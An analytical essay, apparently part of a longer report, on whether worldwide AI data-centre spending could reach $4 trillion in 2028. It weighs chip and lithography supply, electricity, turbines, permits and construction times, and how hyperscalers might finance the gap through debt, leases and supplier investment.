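In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Dean multiplied two trends to get that rate. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient, and factories would make 1.65 times as many, measured by area of silicon. Packaging and memory capacity determined the production figure. Dean expected raw capacity for both to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

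Dean's forecast has been more accurate for computing than for spending. It put the stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But it put spending at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Spending is instead reaching $1 trillion in 2026, and judging by Epoch AI's growth rate, it isn't buying much more computing than Dean predicted. Higher prices probably explain part of the difference, and payments for future sites may explain more.

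Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. If spending reaches $1.5 trillion in 2027, as TrendForce expects, growth by a factor of 1.25 would bring it to $1.9 trillion in 2028 at constant prices. Prices would have to more than double that year for spending to reach $4 trillion.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, also predicts a slowdown, mainly because of lithography. It predicts that the stock will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, with yearly growth falling from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. The $4 trillion forecast could still hold, because yearly construction can keep rising while the stock's growth rate falls. A smooth slowdown that fits these numbers would add roughly 50 to 80 GW in 2028, depending on how soon the growth rate drops. At $50 billion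 per gigawatt, that would cost $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion.

However, the starting point may be too high. Epoch AI put the power needs of all the AI chips it had counted at just over 10 GW in January 2026, about a third of the figure in Europe 2031. Europe 2031 measures data-centre capacity, which includes more than the chips, but this hardly accounts for such a large difference. If the 2026 stock was smaller, the same growth rates lead to less construction in 2028.

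Patel comes closest to predicting $4 trillion. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* summarises a second interview, from August 2026, in which he expected the industry to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. Spending would rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion in 2028, including more than $2 trillion for computing equipment.

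In this forecast, capacity additions grow by a factor of 2.3 over two years while spending grows three- or fourfold. At Foxconn's price, 70 GW would cost $3.3 trillion. To reach $4 trillion, the other $0.7 trillion would have to come from higher prices or from work on sites that open later. In March, Patel described such early spending at Google, saying that a large part of its budget was going to deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and to data centres for 2027. Companies that expect to keep growing in 2029 and 2030 could therefore spend $4 trillion in 2028 without installing that much capacity within the year.

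By Patel's own March figures, though, 70 GW of Rubin systems would take 4.3 million advanced wafers, more than 80% of what the world would produce in 2028 if output grew 15% a year. Unless TSMC expands faster than that, AI would leave very little capacity for phones and PCs. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States alone will add 21 GW of capacity in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. TMTPost used that forecast to estimate spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2030, two years later than Patel's estimate.

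### Whether high prices will bring more supply

Buyers could pay for much faster expansion. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, point out that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have covered TSMC's capex for the previous three years. Dylan Patel estimates that the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its price, the data centre would cost some 2% more, which buyers would hardly notice if it got them more chips. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean conclude that people underestimate how much supply can respond to price.

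TSMC increased its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years once it saw the demand. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Long-term commitments like Nvidia's also reduce suppliers' risk of being left with idle factories.

But packaging is much simpler than the other steps, as Dylan Patel says. An EUV machine has about 18 ultra-precise mirrors, and he guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists at the optics company Zeiss work on them. ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Extra money can't do much about any of this within two years.

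Suppliers are also wary of expanding because the chip industry has gone through many booms and busts. Dylan Patel says each company in the supply chain plans for somewhat less than its customers ask for, so firms at the far end, such as ASML, plan for much less than AI developers want. He expects ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion, and thinks lithography will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

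Chipmakers could get around some of these limits by making AI chips in older factories, which have capacity that isn't used for AI. Dylan Patel considers this possible if computing becomes valuable enough, but unlikely on a large scale. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so a model has to run across more chips, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. Money spent on these chips would still count as AI spending, despite their inefficiency.

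A factory takes two to three years to build, so one that a customer agrees to fund at the end of 2026 would start production between late 2028 and the end of 2029. High prices can therefore increase chip supply much more in 2029 and 2030 than in 2028.

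## Whether enough electricity and buildings can be ready

At the costs per gigawatt given above, $4 trillion would buy roughly 80 to 125 GW of data centres in one year. The large AI sites now under construction will need only about 50 GW in total, and most sites that open in 2028 have to be under construction by about the end of 2026. Spending could still be higher than the working capacity suggests, because companies pay for much of a data centre before it opens.

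### What the electricity projections imply

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known projections of data centres' electricity use. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts that use at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The figure for 2025 was 485 TWh, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average load would grow by

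(1,000 − 485) TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 59 GW

over five years.

However, builders have to install much more capacity than the average load, because servers don't always run at full power and operators keep some capacity spare. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a news article about the same IEA report, gives 120 GW of new capacity by the end of the decade, about twice the added load. Operators also fill new sites with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A site that opens in late 2030 adds its full capacity to the total but uses little electricity that year.

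If new sites keep drawing about half their capacity on average, 80 to 125 GW would use 340 to 540 TWh a year. One year of $4 trillion spending would therefore add between two-thirds and all of the electricity use that the IEA expects data centres to add by 2030.

The IEA's investment forecast is just as far below the forecast of $4 trillion a year by 2028. The IEA expects data-centre investment to total about $4 trillion by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, Eastmoney reported. Dividing that total by 120 GW gives $33 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost per gigawatt of the New Carlisle site.

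But the total looks too low. If it covers 2026 to 2030 and companies spend $1 trillion in 2026, spending would have to fall to an average of $750 billion a year over the next four years. The IEA may include fewer kinds of spending than Goldman Sachs' economists do, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The IEA's electricity projection also assumes that growth slows sharply. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Using satellite images, the IEA found that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months, which means it more than doubled each year. Yet the IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres only to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. It says shortages throughout the supply chain have made faster growth less likely in the near term, and that growth could exceed its projection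 after 2030.

The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or proposed and doesn't assume that governments will meet their announced goals. It isn't an upper limit, and the IEA's figure was 950 TWh as recently as April. The projection is decent evidence that energy specialists don't expect anything like 80 GW a year, but weak evidence that growth that fast is impossible.

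The world could generate enough electricity. Even 1,000 TWh would be about 3% of global demand in 2030. Delivering a gigawatt to one place within two years is much harder.

### What builders have under construction

The IEA's satellite tracking found 93 large AI data centres under construction, which will need about 50 GW, according to O'Sullivan. That is about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. If these sites opened evenly over the next two years, they would add 25 GW a year, less than a third of the 80 GW that $4 trillion would buy at the prices of the newest systems. The count leaves out smaller sites and any that start soon and finish quickly, so the amount added in 2028 should be higher.

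Dylan Patel expects 70 GW in 2028, which would require a lot of construction beyond those 93 sites. In the SemiAnalysis forecast that TMTPost cites, the United States adds about 42 GW in 2028 if growth is steady. Other countries would then have to add nearly as much for the world to reach 80 GW.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows how quickly companies can build. It covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The researchers use satellite images and permits to work out when each building went up and how much power it can use. Cooling equipment on roofs and beside buildings helps them estimate the power, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The sample favours very large sites, so it may not be a good guide to construction at smaller ones.

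The largest sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, but build times vary a lot. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 with no computing power in February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100 chips by October. Google's site in Midlothian, Texas, took about 18 months from its first entry in the list to its first computing power. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana enters the list in December 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to start operating until January 2028, when it would be the largest in the world.

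Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. These records describe only the biggest site, so they can rise much faster than total construction as companies concentrate their chips in fewer places. If total construction also grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from Patel's 30 GW in 2026, it would reach about 160 GW in 2028, far more than $4 trillion would buy.

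Plans for the largest sites also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's list, compiled in June 2026, had the largest site's computing capacity rising from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. On the earlier seven-month trend, it would reach 6.5 million. Developers may have added or enlarged sites since June, but a rival to Hyperion opening in early 2028 would probably need to be under construction already.

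Announced capacity is a poor guide to what will open. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Energy Central, a trade publication, reported in April 2026 that a planned 17 GW site in Amarillo, Texas, had no tenant and no buildings. Its developer, Fermi America, had also lost its chief executive soon after raising $746 million on the stock market.

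### How long each part takes

A data centre needs a building, transformers to lower the voltage, and either a grid connection or its own generators. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post about the IEA's April analysis, puts the wait at two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. O'Sullivan puts it at two to four years for transformers and up to five for the largest, up from six to twelve months in the past. A new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long to complete as the data centre it serves.

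| Item | Typical time | Ready if started or ordered in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Just under 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Transformer | 2 to 4 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
| High-voltage line or substation | 4 to 6 years | Late 2030 to late 2032 |
| Gas turbine | 5 years | Late 2031 |

Data centres that open in 2028 will therefore rely mostly on equipment already ordered and on grid capacity that exists or is under construction. A hyperscaler that booked turbines or transformers early can still expand quickly, but a newcomer has to buy someone else's place in the queue.

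#### Grid connections

More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as large users such as data centres, so it is a poor guide to how much power data centres will need. Many developers also apply in several places and build in only one.

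Grid operators could connect more sites without new lines if data centres agreed to use less power at busy times. Operators size the network for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and for most of the year much of it is idle. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* cites a Duke University study which found that the US grid could take another 76 GW if data centres cut their use for 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year.

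If growth is steady, SemiAnalysis' forecast implies that the United States will add about 93 GW from 2026 to 2028. The spare 76 GW would cover most of that if the capacity were in the right places and grid operators changed their rules in time. The IEA also thinks flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the projects in the queue.

Flexible power use would cost data centres very little. Foxconn estimates that a gigawatt site contains $32 billion of computing hardware. If that hardware lasts three years, shutting the whole site for 22 hours a year would waste about $27 million of its value each year. Batteries could cover some of those hours. Many AI sites need them anyway, because their power use can change by more than half of its maximum within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

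#### Gas turbines and on-site power

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, mostly from natural gas. *The IEA Weighs in* reports 70 GW of proposed on-site capacity, of which only 5.6 GW, or 8%, is under construction. The IEA found that about a fifth of US on-site gas projects had started, but this seems to be a share of projects, not capacity, and it includes sites where workers have only cleared the land.

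Data centres without a grid connection need spare generators in case one fails. The IEA estimates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. It expects on-site gas to power about 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. Even the top of that range is only about a third of the 80 GW needed for 2028 alone.

Turbine production would limit anything much larger. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. According to Dwarkesh Patel and Dean, the three largest manufacturers expected to sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, enough for around 100 GW, or 20 GW a year. If data centres bought all of them and installed the spare capacity that the IEA recommends, a year's production could power only 12 to 15 GW of computing, and utilities want turbines too. Developers can also use smaller engines and fuel cells, which come from other factories, but production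 of these would have to expand enormously to make up the difference.

Solar panels are plentiful, but a data centre that runs on solar alone needs 4 to 7 GW of panels for every gigawatt it uses, plus many batteries. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean estimate that one such site could take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, or about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers with simpler panels that don't follow the sun. Technology companies have also signed contracts for small nuclear reactors, but O'Sullivan reports that none will arrive before the next decade.

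#### Workers

More than 5,000 people work on the 1.2 GW site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean scale this up to 417,000 people for 100 GW, which would be about 333,000 for 80 GW. The United States has around 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so they think high pay could attract enough people, at least for the next few years.

The estimate of workers needed is too low if it is meant to cover 80 GW every year. If each site takes two years to build, work on next year's sites overlaps with work on this year's, so builders could need up to twice as many people at once. That is still a small share of construction workers, even in the United States alone. Electricians and other specialists are harder to find, and training them takes years. Companies can reduce the work on site by having factories assemble cooling and power equipment into large modules.

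#### Permits and local opposition

Developers also need permission to build, and residents increasingly object to data centres over electricity prices and the environment. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the number of projects is straining planning systems and delaying approvals. In some of the largest markets, the planned sites would together use more electricity than the whole local grid supplies at its peak.

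Some authorities have already set limits. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin in 2022. A milder Texas law, passed in 2025, requires large new users to be able to cut consumption in a grid emergency. Developers can move elsewhere, but they then have to start again with land, permits and a grid connection, and could easily fail to finish by 2028.

### The case for paying more

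Dwarkesh Patel and Dean argue that electricity won't delay the build-out for long because it costs so little compared with chips. They put power generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost. In Lee and Greenbaum's model for Goldman Sachs, new power supply is about 5% of spending. At those shares, paying twice as much for power would raise buyers' total costs by only 5% to 7%.

Delays are much more expensive. If $32 billion of hardware lasts three years, each month in which it sits idle wastes about $0.9 billion:

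$32 billion / 36 months ≈ $0.9 billion per month

Lee and Greenbaum assume that power supply costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Doubling that price would therefore be worthwhile if it let a site open three months sooner. (This assumes that the chips would otherwise sit unused. A company that learns of a delay early enough can send them to another site or postpone the order, so the saving is often smaller.)

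Data-centre companies could also pay turbine makers enough to persuade them to expand. The three turbine makers together invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If data-centre companies paid $200 billion for 100 GW of turbines instead of $100 billion, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Turbine makers hesitate to expand because they built too many factories for a boom in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. Very high prices, paid in advance, would remove much of the risk of expanding.

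The argument is convincing for the early 2030s but much less so for 2028. A company that pays double can get a turbine before a utility does, but that doesn't increase the number made that year. Making more turbines requires new production lines and trained workers. *The IEA Weighs in* forecasts that manufacturers will expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Money helps even less with permits, although a developer can offer to pay for grid upgrades or give the local community a share of the benefits.

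Money probably helps most where equipment already exists. Buyers can install batteries in exchange for a faster grid connection, take over sites that other industries have left, or pay utilities to keep old power stations open. Each can add capacity within two years, but buyers take the best sites first, so later projects have worse ones to choose from.

Higher power prices would also count towards the $4 trillion, but the effect would be small because power is a small share of the cost. If power supply cost twice as much, the same data centres would cost about $4.2 trillion instead of $4 trillion.

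### Spending before the power arrives

Companies pay for part of a data centre well before it opens, as Google has done with its deposits on gas turbines. Chips are the largest expense and usually come last, so that they don't age in a warehouse.

A simple model gives an idea of how much the early payments matter. Suppose that companies pay for computing equipment, 65% of the cost, in the year a site opens, and for everything else a year earlier. If *C* is the full cost of all the sites that open in a given year, then

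capex in 2028 = 0.65 × *C*₂₀₂₈ + 0.35 × *C*₂₀₂₉

| Growth in the cost of new sites from 2028 to 2029 | Cost of sites opening in 2028, if capex is $4 trillion | Capacity opening in 2028, at $50 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 trillion | 80 GW |
| 50% | $3.4 trillion | 68 GW |
| 100% | $3.0 trillion | 59 GW |

If companies expected construction to grow by half in 2029, they could spend $4 trillion in 2028 while opening only 68 GW that year, slightly less than Dylan Patel's forecast, because some of the money would go to sites opening in 2029. They would need to be confident about 2029 and to have found sites for even more capacity. If they expected construction to shrink, they would spend less in 2028 than the cost of the sites opening that year, because they would already have paid part of that cost.

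Chips can also arrive before the electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings and could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. O'Sullivan likewise describes finished data centres waiting for a connection. Chip purchases count as capex whether or not the chips are running, so a power shortage doesn't reduce spending straight away.

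A shortage of power would before long lead companies to delay chip orders. Suppose companies bought chips for 80 GW in 2028 but could power only 60 GW. About $640 billion of hardware would sit idle, and it would lose more than $100 billion of its value in six months. Some companies would accept a short delay to keep their place in Nvidia's queue. But a company that expected to wait a year would do better to order later, since the next generation of chips will probably do much more for the same money and electricity.

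## Who would pay: cash flow, debt and leases

AI infrastructure spending of $4 trillion in 2028 would be about three or four times the cash the hyperscalers' operations are likely to generate that year. Investors, lenders and other buyers would have to supply the remaining $2.6 trillion to $2.9 trillion, which is more than US companies raised from bonds in 2024. The hyperscalers can borrow far more than they do now, but probably not that much in one year.

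### How companies pay for a data centre

The simplest way for a company to fund capex is to use operating cash flow. Whatever remains after capex is free cash flow, which the company can save, pay out as dividends or use to buy back shares. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to use its savings or raise money from outside.

A bond is a loan that many investors share and can trade. The company owes interest and repayment even if the data centre earns nothing. Money raised by selling new shares doesn't have to be repaid, but existing shareholders are left with a smaller part of future profits. Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. It usually costs more, but the lender can fit the terms to a single project.

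Companies can also rent a site that someone else builds. In larger deals, investors set up a separate project company, which borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to a hyperscaler. The project company's lenders have a claim on the site and the rent, but usually not on the hyperscaler's other assets. To get better terms, the hyperscaler may offer a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the site is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. Suppliers also sometimes invest in their customers or guarantee their customers' debts.

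| Source of money | Who loses if the data centre earns too little |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | The company's shareholders |
| Bonds | Shareholders first, then bondholders if the company can't pay |
| New shares | Old and new shareholders |
| Private credit | The borrower's owners first, then the fund's investors |
| Lease | The tenant until the lease ends, then the landlord |
| Project company | Its owners and then its lenders, unless the hyperscaler gave a guarantee |
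| Supplier financing | The supplier, which may lose its investment and a customer together |

Neoclouds depend most on outside money. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and interest expense of $846 million, 23% of revenue. Its free cash flow was about −$7.5 billion. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance, and CoreWeave expects $9 billion of such prepayments. These prepayments work much like loans, and customers could lose the money if CoreWeave failed before delivering the computing.

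### Capex has overtaken operating cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' cash capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would pass operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at different dates moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters. Epoch AI left finance leases out of this comparison because a company pays little cash when it signs one.

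*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left after capex. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the change to the second quarter, slightly earlier than Epoch AI's central estimate.

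The table uses the latest accounts, including Amazon (2026), Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Capex for Amazon and operating cash flow for Meta and Oracle are calculated from the other two figures in each row.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends |
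|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | Quarter to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | Early 2027 |
| Oracle | Quarter to August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | Before mid-2026 |
| Meta | Quarter to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Quarter to September 2026 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | Third quarter of 2028 |

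Alphabet and Meta crossed well ahead of their trends, though Meta's case is marginal because its figure also deducts repayments on finance leases. Amazon's position worsened fastest. It reported free cash flow of −$7.6 billion for the year to June, so its third quarter was about $35 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025, when it roughly broke even. The other four companies together had about $2 billion left over in the latest quarter, so Amazon accounts for the group's entire deficit.

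Oracle's operating cash flow was larger than its revenue of $19.3 billion, which suggests that much of the cash came from customers paying in advance. These payments reduce how much Oracle has to borrow, but the customers have to fund them, and some may be borrowing to do so.

The companies have already used one of their easier sources of cash by cutting share buybacks 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over nine months, according to Ehsan. Stopping buybacks altogether would free little more. Dividends took another $37 billion. All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years, even though the companies pay for it upfront.

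Even before the latest results, analysts expected the gap to widen. They expected the five companies' yearly capex to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026).

### The gap in 2028

At the pace of the first nine months, the hyperscalers will generate about $724 billion from operations in 2026. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Amazon collects a lot of cash in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow then grows by a factor *g* each year, the amount that $4 trillion of spending would require from other sources is

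gap in 2028 = $4 trillion − $724 billion × *g*²

| | Growth of 23% a year | Growth of 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2028 | $1.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Gap | $2.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Gap as a share of spending | 73% | 65% |

The lower rate is Epoch AI's trend. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS revenue to grow at roughly the higher rate in 2027 and 2028. It is generous to assume that the cash flow of all five companies will grow as fast as Amazon's cloud business.

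Bank of America was more cautious. In December 2025 it expected the five companies' operating cash flow to rise from $577 billion that year to $1.1 trillion in 2029, or about 18% a year, according to Fortune (2025). It expected capex to reach only $632 billion in 2029, a level the companies will pass in 2026.

The hyperscalers wouldn't have to fill the whole gap, because the $4 trillion is worldwide spending. If Chinese cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses paid $500 billion from their own funds, the remaining gap would be $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

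The industry association SIFMA counted about $2 trillion of US corporate bond sales in 2024, including bonds from banks. Much of that money repaid old bonds that were coming due. The International Monetary Fund estimated the private credit market at about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2023. That total covers loans and commitments built up over many years, so much less is available for new lending in any one year. Both markets have probably grown since, but AI companies would still need more money than either could easily provide.

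More recent bond data support the same conclusion. US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, according to an S&P Global report summarised in The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. The whole US technology sector accounted for 19% of bond sales by non-financial companies worldwide. If hyperscalers made up nearly all of the sector's share, those worldwide sales were about $600 billion in the quarter, or $2.4 trillion a year. To fill the gap in 2028, worldwide sales would have to roughly double, and all the extra money would have to go to AI.

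Selling enough shares to cover the gap wouldn't be easier. Microsoft and Alphabet were together worth about $7.3 trillion at the end of October, and the gap is more than a third of that.

Lower spending would be much easier to finance. If hyperscaler capex grew 72% a year, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2028 and exceed operating cash flow by about $1.2 trillion, assuming cash flow grew 23% a year. With the same cash flow, the analysts' consensus of $1.2 trillion in capex would leave a gap of about $100 billion. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the research firm Arete projects a gap of $600 billion for the largest cloud companies.

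### How much more the hyperscalers can borrow

The hyperscalers started with little debt. Bank of America expected them to owe $433 billion at the end of 2025, about 0.75 times that year's operating cash flow, down from 0.94 times in 2023. If operating cash flow grows 23% a year and they let debt rise to twice that year's cash flow by 2028, they could borrow about $1.8 trillion more over three years. But the gap in 2028 alone would be $2.9 trillion.

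If the hyperscalers borrowed the whole $2.9 trillion, their debt would be at least three times their operating cash flow. At an interest rate of 5%, the new debt would cost $145 billion a year, or 13% of operating cash flow. They could afford that, but finding buyers for so many bonds would be harder, especially if the companies planned to borrow as much again in 2029.

Investors have been willing to lend much more so far. The five companies sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). S&P counts only $70 billion for 2025, presumably because it includes fewer kinds of debt. FactSet (2026) found that new debt rose from 9% of the companies' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. If debt still paid for 32% of spending at $4 trillion a year, new borrowing would come to $1.3 trillion a year, about half of the gap.

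Companies are selling shares as well. Alphabet arranged an $84.75 billion share sale in June, and Oracle plans to raise $40 billion from debt and shares together in the fiscal year to May 2027. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities and no announced plan to raise money. But Meta is creating a class of non-voting shares, which it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

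*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (S&P Global Ratings, 2026) predicts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, with no recovery before 2029. S&P's spring report had expected a recovery to begin in 2027 or 2028, and warned that the companies' credit ratings could suffer if cash flow didn't improve. S&P seems to think the companies can finance several years of deficits, but it has modeled capex growth slowing from 2028, not spending more than doubling that year.

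In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic's build-out, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing for leading AI models. This is useful evidence because a developer is a riskier borrower than a hyperscaler. However, the conclusion concerns the near term, and a market that can finance Anthropic's next data centres may not be able to finance $4 trillion a year.

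Bond investors also appear to be getting harder to satisfy. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said orders for new hyperscaler bonds fell from about five times the amount on offer in February to twice the amount in July, according to Webull. In one deal, the issuer offered an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of yield on its longest bonds and attracted orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March.

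Two orders for every bond are still plenty. The ratio also falls if companies sell more bonds while demand stays the same. But higher yields suggest that the companies are starting to run out of the most willing buyers. Many investors limit how much they lend to any one company, and five companies account for most of this borrowing.

The hyperscalers have responded by looking abroad for buyers for their debt. Partway through 2026, they had raised the equivalent of $62 billion in euros, yen and other currencies, and $107 billion at home, according to figures from the research firm CreditSights in GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids*. Borrowing abroad widens the pool of lenders, but other markets are smaller than the American one.

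Some hyperscalers can borrow more easily than others. 凤凰网科技 reported that Oracle owes $125 billion and has less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger rivals. Microsoft still generates more cash than it spends, but it expects capex of over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, close to the $58 billion its operations generated in the previous quarter.

### Leases and guarantees

The hyperscalers' debts understate what they have promised to pay. A Moody's analysis reported by Fortune found that by February 2026 they had made $969 billion of commitments, including $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started and so weren't on their balance sheets. KBRA's *AI Credit* describes these commitments as an increasingly important part of credit risk. A Nikkei study cited by Fortune (2026) found that US technology giants' "hidden debt" had grown eightfold.

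The $662 billion in rent is more than the $433 billion of debt, but the companies will pay it over many years. If the leases ran for 15 years, the rent would average about $44 billion a year, or 6% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026. They can easily afford that today, but they will still owe the rent if demand for AI falls, when their cash flow may be lower too.

Leases also don't reduce the amount of money the world has to raise. If a hyperscaler rents a $10 billion data centre, its landlord has to raise the $10 billion. The landlord can borrow cheaply because a creditworthy tenant has promised to pay rent, so lenders still rely on the hyperscaler's credit. Leases and project companies can bring in investors who wouldn't buy a hyperscaler's bonds, such as property funds, but they can't multiply the hyperscaler's ability to pay.

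Guarantees have similar limits. Nvidia has put conditions on $118 billion of its guarantees. If a customer fails and the conditions aren't met, the lender or landlord may bear the loss, so a careful lender will give these guarantees less weight than unconditional ones. Nvidia also earns most of its money from AI, so it would have to pay out on guarantees when its own sales were falling.

### Circular financing

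In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. That would be $10 billion per gigawatt.

For each gigawatt, at Huang's prices, Nvidia would invest $10 billion and make $40 billion in sales, while OpenAI and its partners would need to raise another $50 billion elsewhere. Nvidia's investment would make the $50 billion easier to raise because Nvidia, as a shareholder, would lose its $10 billion before lenders lost anything. In this way, a fairly small amount of supplier money can support much more spending.

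Supplier funding can also disappear quickly. The letter of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI didn't bind either company, and when OpenAI raised money in February 2026, Nvidia put in $30 billion. If a supplier withdraws its share of a project's funding, lenders may refuse to provide theirs, so losing $10 billion from a supplier can stop a $60 billion project.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic creates a similar loop, since Anthropic rents computing from Amazon. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly on its Anthropic investments, and net income of $62.6 billion. These were paper gains, so they didn't pay for any data centres. But when investors value Anthropic more highly, it can raise more money and rent more computing, which gives Amazon a reason to build more data centres.

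If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon could take a loss on its stake in the company and face lower demand for its servers at the same time. Such investments already reduced Alphabet's profit in the third quarter, when it recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings.

Supplier investment is an ordinary way to finance a young industry, and these customers do use the computers they buy or rent. The loop becomes dangerous if AI developers' revenue doesn't grow enough to replace investors' money. The loop also makes current demand look more secure than it is, because some orders depend on suppliers being willing to keep investing.

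### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors became more worried about cash flow during the October results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after it reported that capex had exceeded operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Intraday estimates put the loss in market value at $480 billion to $511 billion, almost six times the amount Alphabet had set out to raise in June. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading the same day.

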